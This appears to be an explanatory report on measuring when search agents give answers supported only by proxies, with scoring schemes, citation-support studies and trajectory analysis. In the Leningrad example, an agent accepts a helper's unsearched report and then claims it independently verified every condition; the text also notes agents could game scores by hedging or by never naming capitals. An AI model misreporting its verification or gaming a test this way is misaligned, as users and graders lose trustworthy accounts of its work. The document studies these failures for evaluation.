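Errors in the answer key can distort the measured proxy rate. Deng and colleagues checked 150 of their questions by hand and found that at least 94% of the answers in each group were correct. That is a good result for such puzzles, but it would allow up to 12 wrong answers among 200 items, when a true proxy rate of 10% would produce only 20 capital answers. If several institutes had recently moved to the capital and the key still listed their old locations, an agent that found the new addresses would appear to be taking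 the shortcut.

Someone should therefore check each address shortly before the test, preferably in two sources, and save a copy of the pages. The sources may disagree because an organisation can have its registered seat in one city and its staff in another, so the question has to specify which one it means. It is best to leave out organisations with several equal offices, and places whose country or capital is disputed.

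Names can reveal the answer. An agent could place the "Utrecht Soil Institute" correctly without reading the page. "Veldmaat" is less obvious, but it sounds Dutch, so an agent may think of Amsterdam even when the page doesn't mention the nationality. The version without either sentence measures this effect, as long as the researcher uses the same name in every version.

Discarding questions because an agent answers them correctly also inflates the measured error rate. If an agent names the capital on 20 of 200 items and the researcher discards 100 that it answered correctly, the apparent rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model's answers to select or edit items, because the set then reflects that model's weaknesses. Deng and colleagues ran an agent on their draft questions and rewrote the easy ones, which is reasonable for training material but would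 distort an estimate of how often an error occurs.

Models can still help write and check the pages, though preferably a model shouldn't check pages it wrote itself. In Muhamed and colleagues' study, models approved 91.0% of their own edits and 82.1% of other models' edits. The team kept an edit only if all the models approved it, and a human expert then approved 93.1% of a sample from the single-passage set.

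Finally, an agent can do well on diverging items by learning never to answer with a capital. This could easily happen if a developer trained it on a set in which every capital was wrong. Such an agent would have a proxy rate of zero but would misplace every organisation that is in Amsterdam. Matching items with the address on the page expose this habit, so they need to be as common as diverging items and look the same. Even then, as Gardner and colleagues note, such a set can reveal that a model has a fault but can't prove that it has none. For example, an agent that has stopped guessing capitals may still give a parent company's city for a subsidiary.

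## How to score the answer together with its evidence

When the proxy happens to be right, a guess and a well-supported answer both match the answer key, so a grader also has to look at the evidence.

### Five outcomes

A simple scheme sorts each reply by its answer and its evidence.

| Outcome | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right with direct evidence | Correct | A passage states the answer or strictly implies it |
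| Right from a proxy | Correct | Only a neighbouring fact |
| Wrong from a proxy | Incorrect | Only a neighbouring fact |
| Wrong otherwise | Incorrect | Anything else, such as a false page or no source at all |
| Abstention | None | The agent replies that the evidence doesn't establish the answer |

Suppose three agents are asked where the Veldmaat Institute has its office, which is in Utrecht. The first answers "Utrecht" and cites a contact page with the address, so its reply is right with direct evidence. The second also answers "Utrecht" but cites a biography of the director, who teaches at Utrecht University, so its reply is right from a proxy. The third answers "Amsterdam" and cites a page that describes the institute as Dutch, so its reply is wrong from a proxy. An answer key would give both "Utrecht" replies full marks, although the second agent's method would fail whenever a director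 teaches in a different city from the institute.

An agent may answer "Utrecht" from memory and cite nothing. This fits none of the five outcomes, so a grader should count such replies separately. A reply like "I found no address, but my guess is Amsterdam" counts as an abstention, because the user learns that the evidence doesn't settle the question. An agent could exploit this rule by hedging every reply, so a hedge should count as a failure when the address was on the page.

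The five counts are more informative than any single score. The agent described earlier, which finds 50 of 100 addresses and names the capital for the rest, scores 80% against an answer key. Under the scheme, 50 of its replies are right with direct evidence, 30 are right from a proxy and 20 are wrong from a proxy.

Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, also separates what the text contains from how well a system reads it:

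accuracy = L × R + G

L is the share of questions that can be answered from the available text, R is the share of those that the system answers correctly, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck. For the agent above, if the pages give exactly 50 addresses, L × R + G = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.8.

Most of a system's correct answers can be lucky guesses. Al Ameen tests what outsiders can infer from public records about the private affairs of 16 invented firms. Al Ameen's own system got 512 of 1,842 answers right, but 465 of these were guesses of the most common answer. Of those guesses, 359 were "no", for example when the question was whether a firm was about to be acquired. Firms don't announce that they aren't being acquired, so no evidence could have supported these answers.

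### Citations that exist and citations that support

The easiest check is whether a claim has a citation. A grading rubric in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) starts with this check. A claim passes it by citing a retrieved document on the same subject, even if the claim is inferred and the document doesn't fully prove it. "Amsterdam" with a link to the Veldmaat page would pass.

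Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, found that citations can be real without fully supporting the claims they are attached to. Three open-weight models used biomedical databases to research unsolved questions. About 35 of their 4,863 citations (0.7%) led to no real record. A model then read the title and abstract behind 4,649 of the real citations and judged whether they supported the claims. It found full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and none for 15.9%.

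In one case with no support, a model put a vaccine's efficacy at about 91% and cited an ophthalmology paper. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, so the error was a faulty link rather than a proxy. Partial support is closer to the Veldmaat error, because a page with the word "Dutch" supports part of the claim that the institute is in Amsterdam. But the 46.7% figure for partial support isn't a rate of proxy answers, since a source can fail to fully support a claim in many other ways. Jeong also gives 28.1% for partial support in one place without explaining the difference, and a judge from another developer put the share with no support at 10.6%.

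*CiteVQA* (2026) asks 1,897 questions about PDF documents and gives a model credit only if it answers correctly and also points to the right paragraph, table or figure. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong*, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers but only 59 with this requirement. The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76. This strict rule protects users, who need citations that work, but a wrong citation doesn't show that the model used a proxy, because it may have read the right table and pointed to another.

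An agent can also have good evidence and not cite it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) splits replies into single claims and compares each with the cited pages, then with the other search results. A substantial share of the claims had support only in results that the agent hadn't cited. If an agent read Veldmaat's contact page but linked to the home page, its answer was right and based on direct evidence, but its citation was wrong. A grader who sees only the finished reply would misjudge it, so the grader needs to see the agent's trajectory too.

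### Faulty steps behind correct answers

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined whole trajectories. The researchers ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent systems on 465 tasks, producing 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into spans, such as a round of searching or a check of a source. Annotators marked a span as an error if it contained a mistaken or unsupported commitment that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches and tentative ideas didn't count as errors.

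At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. Judging from the overall figures, about half of all runs succeeded, so roughly 500 reached the right answer with at least one error along the way. These errors include miscalculations and other faults as well as proxies.

One question asked for the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A helper agent reported that Alexis Peri matched, with seven talks. The trajectory contained no searches by the helper, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report and added that it had verified Peri's education and the essay's acknowledgements. Its final reply repeated that it had independently confirmed every condition. The title it gave was correct, so a test that scored only the answer would have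 found nothing wrong.

Errors appeared in 2.9% of the spans where the agents were searching, compared with 60.5% of those where they chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where they wrote the final answer. A grader with limited time should therefore start with the spans where the agent chooses a city or gives it as the answer.

Wang and colleagues label the support for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. "Weak" means the trajectory contains related evidence, but the decisive link is partial, implied or unchecked. The step from "Dutch" to "Amsterdam" fits this definition well, whether or not Amsterdam is the right answer.

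### What made the answer right

A trajectory shows what information an agent had, but not always what it used. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested what agents used by changing a single piece of information. They call the information a success depended on its "success provenance". They ran 135 questions, each requiring several Wikipedia passages, in three conditions: with the original material, with an added source that gives the correct answer, and with the same source giving a wrong answer of the same type.

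| Model | Original material | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The last two columns differ by 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points, which means many successes came from following the value in the added source. Asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film, one model failed with the original material, answered correctly when the added source named Alain Robbe-Grillet, and gave a wrong name when the source gave that name. Supplying the answer also hid a difference in ability between the larger and smaller Qwen models. The larger one led by 5.0 points with the original material but trailed by 0.6 with the answer supplied.

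These are small, older models, and the added source states an answer outright, so the experiment doesn't measure proxies, but its method does apply to them. If a researcher changes the address on Veldmaat's page from Utrecht to Groningen, an agent that reads the address will answer "Groningen". An agent that still answers "Utrecht" probably relied on its memory or on something like the director's biography. Groningen is a better replacement than Amsterdam because an agent could reach Amsterdam by guessing.

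Luo and Peng also split the answer between two sources, neither of which was enough alone, and the models still used it. An automatic signal based on whether one source matched both the question and the answer had worked well before, but it did not pick out these cases. A grader who expects a single decisive sentence will likewise reject some answers that have sufficient evidence.

### Asking again with only the quotation

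A test that takes less work would use only the text that the agent cites. A model in a new session, without search, is given the question and the quotation, and must either answer or reply that the quotation isn't enough to answer the question. It should answer "Utrecht" if the quotation is "Our head office is in Utrecht" and it also has the title of the page, but decline if the quotation is "Veldmaat is a Dutch institute for soil research". This applies the sufficiency label described earlier to the quotation instead of to everything the agent retrieved.

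The new model may take the same shortcut and answer "Amsterdam", which would seem to confirm the original reply. It may be safer to ask whether the quotation could still be true if the office were in Rotterdam. It could, so the quotation doesn't show that the office is in Amsterdam.

No published study appears to have run this test on search agents. Al Ameen's system, which answers without a language model, uses a similar test. It records the pieces of text that a rule used, reruns the rule on those pieces alone, and gives the answer the highest grade only if the rule produces the same answer again. Of the highest-graded answers that the scorer could resolve, 93% were correct, compared with 49–73% of the answers that four language models backed with quotations.

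Such a replay does not catch every error. In one of the highest-graded errors, the system was asked for a firm's headcount, found that salary letters were going out to "around 400 of the team", and answered 400. The firm had 450 employees. Every run gave the same wrong answer because the rule treated a related fact, the number of people receiving letters, as the headcount.

*CiteVQA* used the opposite test during question writing. It removed one document at a time and classed a document as essential if a model couldn't answer without it. This shows whether a source is necessary, but a necessary source may not be sufficient.

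### How far to trust a model as grader

Most of these checks depend on a model's judgement of whether a passage supports a claim. In *SIN-Bench* (2026), models received a scientific paper, a question, an answer and the evidence for it, and had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 rejected irrelevant evidence every time. The models should also have rejected every near miss, where the answer was correct but the evidence was incomplete or ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 41.7% of these, Gemini 3 Pro 25.0% and GPT-5 20.8%, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

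There were only 24 near misses, so the ranking means little. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 9% to 40% for GPT-5. A panel of models had also failed to agree on the near misses, so some of the labels may be debatable.

Newer models do better on a related task. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six current systems whether earlier papers had already answered certain research questions. In their ordinary answers, the systems often described a paper as a near match when it differed from the question in several important ways. But when three of them checked the papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions (87%) and kept 230 of 245 correct ones (94%). Current models can evidently recognise many near misses, although the tasks are too different for a comparison with *SIN-Bench*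 to measure progress.

The systems may still not act on what they recognise. On 40 questions from newly accepted papers, GPT-6 Astra judged 98% to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but plainly told the user so in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Inserting the separate judgement and the checks of the papers into a fixed template raised that share to 95%. Asking all six systems to state their judgement first raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%. For the Veldmaat question, a developer could use a separate call to decide whether the page gives the city, then insert that verdict directly into the reply.

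A correct answer can also mislead a grader. In the Leningrad case, many of the models that read the whole trajectory at once reported no errors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the correct title at the end. Their system, DRIFT, lists the agent's claims, labels the support for each and traces which later steps rely on unsupported ones. For GPT-5.4, DRIFT raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 33.9% to 52.5%, but it used about three times as many tokens and identified the earliest error in only 20.8% of trajectories.

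Even a good grader can distort a low proxy rate. Let p be the true share of correct answers that rest on a proxy, s the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of well-supported answers that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s at 0.87 and f at 0.06, as in Zyskind's checks, a true rate of 25% appears as 26%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A true rate of 5% appears as 10%, since most of the flags are then false alarms. A researcher who knows s and f can correct for this:

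p = (flagged − f) / (s − f)

### What people still have to check

The researcher has to estimate s and f from human labels on the test in question. A random sample may contain few near misses, so the researcher should add more of them. With 100 proxies that people have identified, an estimate of 87% for s has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

Agreement between two models is no substitute for human review. Jeong measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two model judges reached 0.755 on 118 citations, but agreement with people in a preliminary check was only 0.29 and 0.51. Those people weren't medical experts, so the models may have been right in some of the disputed cases. Deciding whether a page gives an institute's address takes much less expertise, though the reviewer must be able to read the page's language.

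For *SIN-Bench*, two or three graduate students reviewed each item independently and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A location test could use the same procedure, but it should also hide the answer key from the reviewers, since knowing that an answer is correct could make weak evidence look stronger. The reviewers need the question, the reply, the cited passages and a written rule on what counts as a strict implication.

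Reviewing whole trajectories takes a long time. Wang and colleagues' seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on the task, or at least 45 minutes per trajectory in total. A location question should go faster because it involves one main claim. In a closed collection of pages, the researcher already knows which sentences give the address, so a program can check whether a reply cites one of them. People then need to read only the replies that cite something else.

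### Credit for a less precise answer

An agent that has found only the word "Dutch" might reply that the institute seems to be in the Netherlands and that it found no city. If only the right city earns a point, this reply scores zero, so even a guess that is unlikely to be right scores higher on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this, and partial credit for the country changes it further. The table gives average scores for the case where the country is certain.

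| Scoring rule | City guess, 30% likely | City guess, 80% likely | "The Netherlands" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city 1, everything else 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but wrong city −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for the right country alone | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

If a guess is right with probability p and the country earns c points, guessing pays only when

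2p − 1 > c, or p > (1 + c) / 2

When c is 0.5, the agent should name a city only if it is more than 75% sure. An agent that finds the Utrecht address still does best by giving the city, since answering "the Netherlands" would score half a point less.

The value of c needn't be arbitrary. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, derive it from how many possibilities an answer rules out:

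credit = log(N / n) / log(N)

A correct answer scores log(N / n) / log(N), where N is the number of possible cities and n is the number that remain after the answer. The data contain 1,092 cities. If 20 of them were in the Netherlands, a correct answer of "the Netherlands" would score log(1,092 / 20) / log(1,092) = 0.57. By the same reasoning, a correct year of birth scores 0.54 if the exact day scores 1 and the possible dates span a thousand years. Wrong answers score −1 at every level of detail, and abstentions score 0.

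This measures how informative an answer is, not always how useful it is. Knowing the country barely helps someone post a letter to the institute, but it may be all they need to check which country's tax law applies. The grader should also require evidence of the country, or partial credit will reward the unsupported step from "Dutch" to "in the Netherlands".

### Training models to match detail to confidence

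Ellinger and Groh also trained models to choose the level of detail themselves. They collected the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 well-known people and sampled 20 answers to each question from a model. The training target was the most detailed value that at least 16 of the answers shared. If the answers named different cities in one country, the target was the country. If they had nothing in common at any level, the target was "I don't know".

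The table shows the average place score, multiplied by 100, for people the models hadn't seen in training. The middle column shows the best result from cutting every answer to one fixed level of detail, such as the country.

| Model | Before training | One fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
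| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

The three smaller models improved with training by more than a fixed level could achieve. Gemma, the largest, improved on dates but got slightly worse on places. Without training, prompting Gemma for the most precise answer it could give reliably raised its score for places to 33.0. Training also made Gemma abstain less often on other kinds of question. When abstentions were ranked above errors, the untrained Gemma did better in 1,103 cases. In 916 of these, the trained version gave a wrong answer where the untrained version had abstained.

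The models answered from memory, so the results don't show how the method would work with search. The method also treats agreement among a model's answers as a sign of knowledge, which is a more basic weakness for the capital-city error. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a model can repeat a false association consistently. If a model has learned only that Veldmaat is Dutch but answers "Amsterdam" 18 times out of 20, the training target is "Amsterdam". A search agent would need a target based on the pages it retrieves, such as the most detailed answer they establish. That would be "Utrecht" if the pages give the address, and at most "the Netherlands" if they don't.
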